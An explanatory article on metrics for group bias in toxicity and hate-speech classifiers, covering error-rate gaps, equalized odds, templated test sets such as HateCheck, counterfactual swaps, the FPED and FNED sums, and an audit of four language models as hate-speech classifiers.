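# Equality-difference metrics for group bias in text classifiers: error-rate gaps, AUC on templated test sets, and their limits

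## Identity-term bias and the basic error measures

A toxicity classifier scores how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. News sites and online platforms use these scores to decide which comments to publish, hold back or check by hand. Early classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online comments, reported that example from their own models in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* and introduced metrics for measuring this fault. They define identity-term bias as a classifier performing better on comments containing some identity terms (words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf") than on comments containing others.

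Outsiders found the same thing in Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service for publishers. Roberts (2017), in *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, reported an Engadget test in which "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% and "I am a man" scored very low. Jigsaw's own slides list a plain announcement, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the metrics apply to any model that sorts text into two classes.

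### Why the word itself looked toxic

Dixon and colleagues traced the fault to their training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice. However, "feminist" was equally common in toxic comments and overall, and "bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than overall.

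Those percentages show how often "gay" appears in toxic comments and in all comments, but a classifier has to estimate how likely a comment containing the word is to be toxic. In a held-out sample of the same data 9.6% of comments were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the toxic share of comments with "gay" as 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. A model that treats the word as a sign of toxicity is therefore right more often than wrong on these comments. A model that used the context would do better, and the neural networks that Dixon and colleagues trained had the capacity to do so. But only about 640 of the 127,820 comments contained the word, too few for training to teach a model to distinguish its uses. Length probably added to the bias, because toxic comments tended to be short, as are nontoxic sentences such as "I am a gay man".

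The 58% partly reflects how researchers collect such data. In *Ex Machina*, the Wikipedia project on which the toxicity work builds, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) found personal attacks in 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments. To get enough attacks to train on, they added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others, and 16.9% of those were attacks. If 1% of the comments in the toxicity data had been toxic instead of 9.6%, with "gay" just as frequent within each class, roughly 11% of the comments containing the word would have been toxic. The word would still have been a warning sign, but a much weaker one. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) estimate that no more than 3% of tweets are harmful, which is why dataset builders commonly search by keyword or by known offender. They warn that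 these shortcuts can tie innocent features of language to the toxic label.

The bias came from a shortage of harmless comments with identity terms in the training data, not from careless raters. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's team had checked the labels behind Perspective, and a second audit found that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic and that raters had labelled them correctly. The Wikipedia table shows a milder imbalance. By the arithmetic above, more than half of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with about a fifth of those containing "Muslim". A comparison across languages also points to the data. In *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”*, AlgorithmWatch ran one harmless comment by "a gay man" through Perspective and got scores of 30% in English, 71% in German and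 5% in French. AlgorithmWatch attributes the spread to different training sets for each language, which is a guess, but the meaning of the sentence can hardly explain it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, the score above which a comment counts as toxic. Talk, a commenting system for publishers, had a default threshold of 0.8, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. The film-festival announcement, which scored 0.82, would have been wrongly classified as toxic at that threshold, but not at 0.85.

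Once there is a threshold, a classifier can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier marks as toxic. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic comments that it marks as non-toxic. Take 1,100 invented comments, 100 of which contain the word "gay":

| Comments | Toxic, marked toxic | Toxic, marked non-toxic | Non-toxic, marked toxic | Non-toxic, marked non-toxic |
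|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "gay" | 54 | 6 | 12 | 28 |
| Without "gay" | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |

The classifier flags 12 of the 40 harmless comments that contain "gay", an FPR of 30%, and 45 of the 900 harmless comments that don't, an FPR of 5%. The FNR is lower with the word, since the classifier misses 6 of 60 toxic comments (10%) that contain it and 20 of 100 (20%) that don't. Both differences are what one would expect if the word raises every score a little, which pushes more harmless and toxic comments over the threshold. Neither difference is visible in the overall accuracy of about 92% (1,017 of 1,100).

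Both rates change when the threshold moves, so researchers also use a measure that needs no threshold, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, explain the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. For example, if three toxic comments score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-toxic ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the toxic comment scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. The other two pairs both involve the non-toxic comment at 0.8. No threshold classifies all six comments correctly. A threshold of 0.35 catches every toxic comment but flags one non-toxic one, while a threshold of 0.85 flags no non-toxic comments but misses two toxic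 ones. With an AUC of 1.0, some threshold would separate the classes perfectly.

A classifier with this bias can still have a high AUC over all comments, because few comments contain any given identity term. The original model of Dixon and colleagues, for example, had an average AUC of 0.96 on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

### Equalized odds and the distance from it

To call the gap between 30% and 5% a bias, one needs a standard for what the rates ought to be. The standard came from work on loans, jobs and college admission. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a condition called equalized odds: given the true outcome Y, the prediction Ŷ must be independent of the protected attribute A, such as race or gender. With two groups and two outcomes this becomes

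P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

If 1 means "toxic", the line for y = 0 requires equal false-positive rates across groups. The line for y = 1 requires the classifier to catch the same share of toxic comments in each group, which makes false-negative rates equal. A score meets the condition when its distribution within each true class is the same for every group, and then the classifier produced by any threshold meets it too.

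Equalized odds allows the true rate of toxicity to differ between groups. In the invented example, 60% of the comments with "gay" are toxic, compared with 10% of the others. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those shares and satisfy equalized odds, since all its error rates are zero. It would fail demographic parity, an older criterion that requires flagging the same share of every group. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity.

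They also defined a weaker condition, equality of opportunity, which requires equal treatment only among people who deserve the "advantaged" outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. The term has two opposite meanings in work on comment classification. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, discuss a detector of dangerous content and treat "not dangerous" as the favoured outcome, so equality of opportunity means equal false-positive rates. Borkan and colleagues treat toxic comments as the positive class, so it means equal true-positive rates, and hence equal false-negative rates. Beutel and colleagues' usage is closer to the original, because commenters want their comments published. Anyone comparing papers has to check which class is treated as positive in each.

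Both false positive and false negative rates are worth measuring. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models as hate-speech classifiers on sentences that differed only in which of seven groups they named. All four were more than 95% accurate with hateful and harmless sentences weighted equally, and differences in false positives between groups largely vanished. But two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. An audit that used only harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" would not have detected this difference, because it would have measured only false positives.

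Exact equality, though, is a poor test for a real classifier. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) show this in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* with a small example, adapted here to toxicity. If a test set has two harmless comments about one group and three about another, the FPR can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 for the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for the second. The rates can match only when the classifier gets all the harmless comments right or all of them wrong. Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it, because rates that match on a sample almost certainly differ somewhat in the population. Woodworth and colleagues therefore measure a predictor's distance from equalized odds as the larger of the FPR and FNR gaps between groups. In the table above, the gaps are 25 points in the FPR and 10 in the FNR, so the distance is 0.25.

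Measuring the size of a gap also shows progress that a yes-or-no test would miss, such as a reduction from 25 points to 5. Beutel and colleagues used an "equality gap" in this way, the absolute difference between two groups in the share of correct predictions within one true class. Their baseline model, which predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000, had a gap between men and women of 0.108 among low earners and 0.059 among high earners. Dixon and colleagues cite this gap as related to their own equality differences, which add up such gaps over a list of identity terms.

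A classifier can have small error-rate gaps between groups and still perform badly. Hardt and colleagues point out that a constant prediction trivially satisfies equalized odds. For example, a model that marks every comment non-toxic has an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 100% for every group. Any measure of the gap therefore needs to be paired with a measure of overall performance.

### From groups of people to words in a comment

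In the loan example, the protected attribute belongs to a person, and the lender may well know it. A comment site usually doesn't know such attributes of its authors or readers. Dixon and colleagues therefore narrowed the definition of bias in steps. They started with a definition from Hardt and colleagues, in which a biased model performs better for some demographic groups than for others. Because they had only the text, they changed this to a model that performs better for *comments about* some groups. Deciding what a comment is about is hard, so they narrowed the definition again to comments that *contain* particular identity terms, and compiled a list of 51 terms by hand.

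The last version is easy to compute, but it differs somewhat from the first. It puts a straight woman's comment about her gay brother in the "gay" group and leaves out a gay man's comment about football. By this definition, a classifier can appear unbiased even if it penalises the dialect some authors write in, or mishandles comments about a group that avoid the listed words. The list also catches words used in unrelated senses, and Dixon and colleagues name "white" and "black" as cases their method handles poorly. They call the focus on a few terms "only a first step". Conversation AI, the research effort behind these models, states on its page *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning* that failing to find a bias on some topic means only that the method of looking for it failed.

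### A biased model and an unfair application

Dixon and colleagues use "bias" to describe the model and "fairness" to describe how its use affects people. They imagine a model that scores every comment containing "gay" above the toxicity threshold, whether or not the comment is toxic. If a site deletes every comment above the threshold, people who want to discuss gay life there can hardly do so. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner, while other commenters wait longer. If the site reviews comments in batches and publishes each batch all at once, the bias may make no difference to any author.

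Actual sites have used scores in other ways. CNN (2017) reported that The New York Times, whose 14 moderators read about 12,000 comments a day, adopted a Jigsaw tool that put the comments most likely to be approved at the front of the queue. A harmless comment with an inflated score would then be reviewed later, not sooner as Dixon and colleagues imagined. Talk warned authors whose comments scored above a threshold and gave them a chance to rephrase. If the new version still scored too high, the system held it for a moderator. Someone whose comment was flagged for the phrase "as a gay man" could remove the phrase or wait for a moderator. Conversation AI advised against fully automated moderation, saying that the models make too many errors.

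Which error measure matters also depends on how the classifier is used. A site that deletes or holds comments needs the false-positive rate for each group at the threshold it has set, and a rate from another threshold may mislead it. A site that only sorts its queue has no threshold, so it needs to know whether harmless comments about one group rank above toxic comments about others.

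## How template-generated test sets are built and what they isolate

Measuring a classifier's error rate for one group requires many toxic and harmless comments that mention the group, and ordinary test data rarely contain enough. Dixon and colleagues held back 31,866 Wikipedia comments for testing. If identity terms were as common there as in the word counts given earlier, about 160 comments contained "gay", ten "bisexual" and six "transgender". Only about one of those six would have been toxic, so the false-negative rate for "transgender" could only have been 0% or 100%. Comments about different groups also differ in topic, length and tone, any of which can cause errors unrelated to the identity term. To avoid both problems, Dixon and colleagues generated a second test set from templates.

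### Building the set

The tester writes short sentence patterns with a gap for an identity term. Some patterns are harmless, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and others are toxic, such as "[term] people are gross and universally terrible". A script then inserts every term from a list of identity terms into every pattern. Each sentence takes its label from its pattern, so nobody has to rate the sentences individually. The tester then runs the classifier on the sentences and computes an FPR and an FNR for each term.

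Dixon and colleagues used their list of 51 terms, from "queer" and "Muslim" to "Canadian" and "middle aged", to produce about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Each term therefore appears in roughly 750 toxic and 750 harmless sentences, however rare it is in real comments.

A handful of patterns can produce a set this large because a pattern may have gaps for words other than the identity term. A pattern with gaps for a name, an adjective and an identity term yields 30,000 sentences when filled from lists of 20 names, 30 adjectives and 50 identity terms. In such a pattern the label depends on the adjective, so a sentence with "nice" is harmless and one with "disgusting" is toxic.

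### What identical patterns isolate

If a classifier flags four of ten harmless template sentences containing "gay" but one of the ten matching sentences containing "Christian", its false-positive rates are 40% and 10%. The two sets of sentences are identical apart from the term, so the term must account for the three extra errors. With real comments, a difference like this could also arise because discussions that mention gay people are more heated, and heated but harmless comments are hard to classify.

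Equal class balance across groups matters for measures, such as accuracy, that mix toxic and harmless sentences. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of harmless sentences and 70% of toxic ones for every group. Its accuracy is 80% for a group whose sentences are half toxic and 86% for a group whose sentences are one-fifth toxic. The FPR and FNR don't have this problem, because each uses only one class. Having the same number of sentences for every term still helps, because the overall rate is then the plain average of the terms' rates. This keeps a common term from dominating the overall FPR, which the false-positive equality difference (FPED) uses as its benchmark.

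Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, call a template set an "unbiased test set". They noticed that a model trained on tweets labelled for sexism classed "You are a good woman" as sexist. A test set drawn from the same tweets would hardly expose this fault, because "woman" is a sign of sexism there too, so a model that relies on the word scores well. In a template set, "woman" appears as often in harmless sentences as in abusive ones, so relying on it does not improve a model's score. "Unbiased" here means that the identity term carries no information about the label. The sentences may still be unlike anything people write, and the choice of patterns may still favour one classifier over another.

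Park and colleagues tested gender only. They filled patterns such as "You are a [adjective] [term]" with matched words like "man" and "woman", which gave 1,152 sentences in 576 pairs. With two groups of equal size, the FPED equals the gap between their false-positive rates. A convolutional network trained on 18,000 tweets labelled for sexism had an average gap of 26 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the same kind of network trained on 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general. Wherever the models differed by gender, the bias was towards the female terms.

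The sexism model's AUC also fell, from 0.91 on ordinary tweets to 0.64 on the templates, but gender bias probably explains only part of that drop. The model was trained to detect sexism, whereas the template labels count any insult as abusive, including "You are a stupid man". A template set can test a classifier fairly only if its labels use the same definition the classifier was trained on.

### Swapping terms in real comments

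The same idea works without invented sentences. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started from comments that people had written, replaced the identity term with each of the other terms on a list, and compared the scores. For a comment x with score f(x), and altered versions x′, their counterfactual token fairness gap is

gap(x) = average over all x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|.

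Their original model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98. With "straight" in place of "gay" the score was 0.02, with "Christian" 0.04, with "Jewish" 0.28 and with "Muslim" 0.46. If these four were the only alternatives, the gap for the first sentence would be the average of the four score differences (0.96, 0.94, 0.70 and 0.52), which is 0.78. The gap for a whole dataset is the average over all comments that contain a listed term. For this model it was 0.14 on short harmless comments from an internet forum and 0.18 on harmless template sentences.

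This measure needs no threshold and detects score changes too small to alter a decision. But it doesn't measure errors, so a classifier can pass the swap test and still be wrong about every comment. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can also fail the test despite having equal error rates for two groups. This can happen if the two terms occur in different kinds of comment and the classifier has learned to handle each term only in the kinds where it occurs.

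The two approaches are more closely related on a template set, because all terms share the same contexts. If a classifier labels all versions of each pattern the same way, its error rates are equal for all terms. But equal error rates don't guarantee matching labels. A classifier that wrongly flags "I am gay" but not "I am Muslim", and "Being Muslim is fun" but not "Being gay is fun", has the same FPR for both terms across these two patterns but treats them differently in each. Reporting the number of patterns with mixed labels alongside the error rates would reveal this.

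In all of these designs, a single word often stands for a whole group. A high FPR for "homosexual" may reflect how the classifier treats that word, which some people find clinical or hostile, more than how it treats sentences that mention gay people. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, therefore used several terms for each group, such as "woman", "female" and "girl", or a set of typically female names, and compared results between groups rather than individual words.

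### HateCheck: a wider range of patterns

The sentences in the 2018 set are blunt, and a classifier can get most of them right by spotting words like "hate" and "terrible". Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a template set that is harder to pass this way. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, most of which monitor and report it. From 59 candidate abilities they chose 29 and wrote a test for each. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, hate phrased as a question, and misspellings meant to avoid detection. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that look like hateful ones. *HateCheck* pairs "I love immigrants" with "I hate immigrants", and "No [term] deserves to die" with a sentence that calls for killing the group.

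HateCheck covers seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. It defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. HateCheck therefore labels an insult such as "You make me sick" as non-hateful, although a toxicity classifier should flag it.

Röttger and colleagues also checked the labels, which they note Dixon and colleagues had not done. Five trained annotators judged each of 3,901 sentences, and for 99.4% of them at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. The team removed the 22 disputed sentences and every other sentence made from the same templates, because removing only the disputed ones would have left some groups with fewer test cases than others. The final set has 3,728 sentences, 69% of them hateful, so unlike the 2018 set it isn't balanced between classes.

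Of four classifiers tested, one, a BERT model trained on 25,000 labelled tweets, correctly classified 35% of the templated sentences about women and 69% to 74% of the same sentences about other groups. A second BERT model, trained on different tweets, did worst on sentences about disabled people, with 37% correct. Since the two models share an architecture, this suggests that which group fared worst depended on the training data.

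Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group, so a comparison of groups showed almost no bias. But it got only 4% of the negated sentences right, such as "No [term] deserves to die", and it made this mistake for all groups. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks that particular weakness. They also note that the suite leaves out context beyond a single short text, languages other than English, and people who belong to two targeted groups at once.

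### When a swap changes more than the group

The argument for templates rests on the assumption that changing the term changes nothing else. This fails most simply when a term breaks the grammar of the sentence. The list of 51 terms includes adjectives, such as "deaf", and words that also serve as nouns, such as "male". "I am a [term] person" suits both, but "I hate all [term]" becomes "I hate all deaf". Park and colleagues used a template made of a verb and a term, and the words for the verb slot included "congrats", which produces "Congrats woman". The comparison would still be valid if a sentence were equally odd with every term, but the oddness varies by term, so a classifier's reaction to broken grammar can be mistaken for a reaction to a group.

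Writing templates more carefully prevents many unnatural sentences. Czarnowska and colleagues, who tested sentiment classifiers, wrote 30 additional patterns for people's names because a general pattern such as "Being [term] makes life really hard" can't take a name. HateCheck's annotators could mark sentences as unrealistic. They marked 23 sentences, each only once.

Words with unrelated senses, such as "black" and "straight", also cause problems. A program that swaps terms in real comments will turn "black coffee" into "Asian coffee" and "go straight home" into "go gay home". Garg and colleagues measured the gap only on comments of at most ten words or word pieces, because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. Templates mostly avoid the problem, since the pattern fixes the meaning. However, a classifier learns its associations with "black" from text about coffee and cars as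 well as people. A low FPR for "black" may therefore come from the word's many neutral uses, and doesn't show that the classifier handles discussions of race well.

Other words in a comment may depend on the identity term. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where replacing only the first word produces an unlikely sentence. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that earlier methods had been shown to work only on short texts or texts with a single identity term, and proposes changing several terms together.

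Swapping the group can also change the correct label, which is a harder problem. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that scores them differently may be right. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected them mainly among toxic comments, where the group named may be what makes the comment an attack, so they reported results for toxic and harmless comments separately.

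Their results fit this expectation. On real comments, the gap was larger for toxic comments (0.24) than for harmless ones (0.14). On template sentences, where the insult is in the template and not in the identity term, the gap was smaller for toxic sentences (0.06) than for harmless ones (0.18). One of the researchers also judged that, of 83 toxic comments that the original model caught but a model trained to ignore identity terms missed, 27 would have had a different label with another identity term. Leaving out toxic comments doesn't remove every such case, because replacing "black" with "white" in a harmless mention of "black power" gives "white power".

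Reclaimed slurs cause a different problem because they can't be swapped between groups. Some Black, gay and female speakers use certain slurs about themselves without hostility, and HateCheck has 81 such sentences. Judging by the slurs they contain, 47 concern gay people, 19 Black people and 15 women. The other four groups have none. These sentences are hard (Perspective got 28% of them right), so they raise the false-positive rate of the groups that have them. Computing this rate for each group over all of HateCheck therefore compares groups on different sentences, which templates were meant to prevent. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the suite to ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

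### Rewording the patterns

Even a perfect swap isolates the effect of a term only within the patterns that somebody chose to write. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much that choice matters. They took five patterns from a later version of Jigsaw's template set, which Jigsaw uses to test Perspective, and wrote 43 rewordings with roughly the same meaning. "[name] is a [adjective] [term]", for example, became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [term]". A small group of language-technology experts reviewed the rewordings, and the team kept those that a majority approved. They then trained one classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, on Wikipedia comments and computed the FPED and its false-negative counterpart, the FNED, for the original and the reworded patterns:

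| Pattern | Sentences | FPED, original | FPED, reworded | FNED, original | FNED, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [name] is a [adjective] [term] | 72,000 | 7.52 | 5.65 | 1.21 | 2.80 |
| You are a [adjective] [term] | 1,600 | 19.2 | 14.9 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Being [term] is [adjective] | 1,600 | 3.71 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 3.42 |
| [verb] [term] | 400 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 5.60 | 2.19 |
| I am / I hate [term] | 100 | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.41 |
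| All | 75,700 | 7.69 | 5.78 | 1.22 | 2.77 |

Overall, rewording cut the FPED by a quarter and more than doubled the FNED, although the classifier and the identity terms stayed the same. For "Being [term] is [adjective]", the original pattern suggests that the classifier's false positive rate varies more between terms than its false negative rate, while the reworded versions suggest the opposite. Results also varied widely between individual rewordings. For "I am / I hate [term]", the standard deviation of the FNED across rewordings was 8.84, which is larger than the average.

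The table also shows that the number of sentences is a poor measure of a test's breadth. One pattern supplies 95% of the set, so the overall figures are almost identical to those for that pattern. Adding more names or adjectives to the pattern would produce thousands of new sentences but almost no new information about other ways of mentioning a group.

Seshadri and colleagues found the same instability in other tasks. In a sentiment test, they checked for a statistically significant difference between a classifier's scores for sentences about men and women. Of 40 rewordings, 13 gave a different result from the original pattern: nine removed a significant difference, three created one and one reversed its direction.

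They conclude that a developer who uses templates to pick the least biased model might pick a different one after a slight change of wording. The toxicity experiment supports this only indirectly, since it involved a single classifier. Rewording might shift the FPED of every classifier by a similar amount and leave their ranking unchanged. Four of the ten versions of the largest pattern also fix its grammar by adding "person" or "individual" after the term, so that "a great deaf" becomes "a great deaf person", and part of the fall in the FPED may come from that. The experiment does show that an FPED can only be interpreted relative to the patterns used to compute it, so values from two different template sets are not comparable.

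### Four language models on the same 421 templates

Wang and Song designed their audit to avoid the uneven coverage in HateCheck. In September 2026 they gave all 3,728 sentences to four language models, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, and asked each model for a label, a confidence score and a short reason. To compare groups, they used only the 421 templates that exist in the same form for all seven groups, 325 hateful and 96 harmless. They set aside 132 templates that exist for only some groups, including the 81 with reclaimed slurs.

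Their measure is the within-template excess error. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the model misclassifies template t when it names group g, and 0 if it gets it right. For a set of templates T, the excess error of group g is

Δ(g) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) · Σₕ e(t, h) ],

where h runs over the six other groups. On hateful templates this gives an excess FNR, and on harmless templates an excess FPR.

Suppose a model is tested on three hateful templates. In the first, it misses only the sentence about women, so the template contributes 1 to the excess FNR for women. In the second, it misses the sentences about women and immigrants, and the contribution is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. In the third, it misses only the sentence about immigrants, and the contribution is −0.17. The excess FNR for women is the average of the three contributions, 0.56. A hard template that the model gets wrong for every group contributes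 0.

Because every group appears in every template, Δ(g) equals the group's own error rate minus the average error rate of the other six. It is calculated like any other gap between error rates, but is controlled because it uses only sentences that all groups share. Wang and Song resampled whole templates with replacement 2,000 times to obtain 95% intervals. This accounts for the seven versions of a template not being independent tests.

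| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess FNR for women, in points (95% interval) | Excess FNR for immigrants, in points (95% interval) | Hateful templates with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) | 2.2% |
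| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) | 0.9% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, hardly distinguishes the four models. It ranks MiniMax last, although MiniMax's error rate on hateful sentences varies least across groups. Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women. If all 32 came from the 325 shared templates, its FNR for women was 9.8%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. The weakness on women that Röttger and colleagues found in one of their BERT models thus recurs, in a much milder form, in models built six years later.

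The models' stated reasons suggest how the difference arises. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classed the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Wang and Song searched the reasons for phrases that drew this distinction. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught others. In 22 of these, its reasons described the sentence about women as personal or not aimed at a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group. The same held for 9 of 16 such templates for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision, and Wang and Song treat the reasons only as the criteria that the models state.

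Some of these sentences may also be asymmetric counterfactuals. GLM treated "I really am just going to murder that woman" as exaggerated frustration with an individual, but it treated the version with "that trans person" as an explicit threat and therefore hateful. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a human reader might hesitate over only the first. But HateCheck's annotators accepted both labels, and this explanation can't account for "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

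To test whether the models simply didn't know that HateCheck counts women as a protected group, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. The excess FNR for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither fall was statistically significant, so the definition may have helped a little, but it clearly did not close the gap. Hy4's excess FNR for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition mentions national origin but not immigration status. Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught without the definition, on the grounds that the list did not include them.

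Over all of HateCheck, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Of its 13 false positives about Black people, 8 were reclaimed slurs, which the 96 shared harmless templates leave out. On those templates, its excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. If the other five false positives all came from the shared templates, the false positive rate there was 5.2%. The reclaimed slurs therefore account for most of the original difference, and the rest comes from about five sentences. Black users who write sentences with reclaimed slurs would still see them flagged, but because of how GLM handles the slurs rather than because it flags any mention of Black people.

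Other errors were not tied to a particular group. MiniMax flagged as hateful 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, almost ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 target an individual or a group without protected status, as in "You are human garbage", and HateCheck labels them non-hateful. Whether these 24 are errors depends on how hate speech is defined, and the models' labels are not obviously wrong.

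Wang and Song name several limits. Template sentences lack the ambiguity, images and changing slang of real posts, so the figures don't estimate how often the models fail on a platform. The audit included only one added definition and no prompts with worked examples. All four models come from Chinese companies, while the test is in English and reflects Western categories of protected groups, so Western models may behave differently. The 26 shared errors also cast doubt on the audit's use of HateCheck's definition as the standard.

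## False-positive and false-negative equality differences

A template set yields a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for every identity term. With 50 terms that makes 100 numbers, too many for a quick comparison of two classifiers. Dixon and colleagues condensed them into two sums, the false-positive equality difference (FPED) and the false-negative equality difference (FNED):

FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPR(t)|

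FNED = Σₜ |FNR − FNR(t)|

Here t runs over the identity terms, FPR(t) and FNR(t) are the error rates on the sentences that contain t, and FPR and FNR are the rates on the whole template set. Both sums are zero when every term has the same error rates, as equalized odds requires.

To compute the false-positive equality difference (FPED), the tester chooses a threshold and turns every score into a decision. The tester then finds the overall false-positive rate and the rate for each term, and adds up the absolute gaps between each term's rate and the overall rate. The false-negative equality difference (FNED) is the same calculation with false-negative rates.

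Take two invented classifiers and four terms that appear equally often:

| Term | FPR, classifier A | Gap | FPR, classifier B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "Muslim" | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "deaf" | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| "Canadian" | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| All sentences | 0.10 | FPED = 0.40 | 0.10 | FPED = 0.40 |

Classifiers A and B both have an FPED of 0.40. But A flags almost a third of the harmless sentences about gay people and few other harmless sentences, while B flags a fifth of those about gay people and a fifth of those about Muslims.

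The FPED measures unequal over-flagging of harmless mentions. The FNED measures unequal detection of abuse, so a high value means that the classifier misses attacks on some groups more often than attacks on others. A word that raises the score of every text containing it usually adds to both sums.

One sum can also be high while the other is near zero. Czarnowska and colleagues found this in a sentiment classifier that labels sentences positive or negative. For sentences about cisgender people, its false-negative rate differed clearly from the overall rate, but its false-positive rate did not.

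### What a single sum leaves out

The FPED doesn't depend on which term has which rate. If classifier A's rates for "gay" and "Canadian" were swapped, its FPED would still be 0.40, although the consequences would be very different. The sum also doesn't show the worst case, which is 0.30 for classifier A and 0.20 for classifier B.

The absolute value also removes the direction of each gap. Suppose one classifier has an FPR of 0.40 for one term and 0.20 for three others, and a second has 0.10 for one term and 0.30 for three others. Both have an overall FPR of 0.25 and an FPED of 0.30, although the first wrongly flags one group more often than the rest and the second wrongly flags one group less often. When the terms are equally frequent, the total of the gaps above the overall rate equals the total of the gaps below it, so half of any FPED comes from groups that the classifier wrongly flags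 less often than average. Similarly, the FNED rises when a classifier is unusually good at detecting abuse of one group.

The sum also grows with the number of terms. Adding four more terms with the same rates to classifier A's test would double its FPED to 0.80, although the typical gap would be no larger. For n equally frequent terms, the maximum is n/2, reached when the classifier flags every harmless sentence for half of the terms and none for the other half. The maximum is therefore 1 for a two-gender test like the one Park and colleagues used, and 25 for a list of 50 terms.

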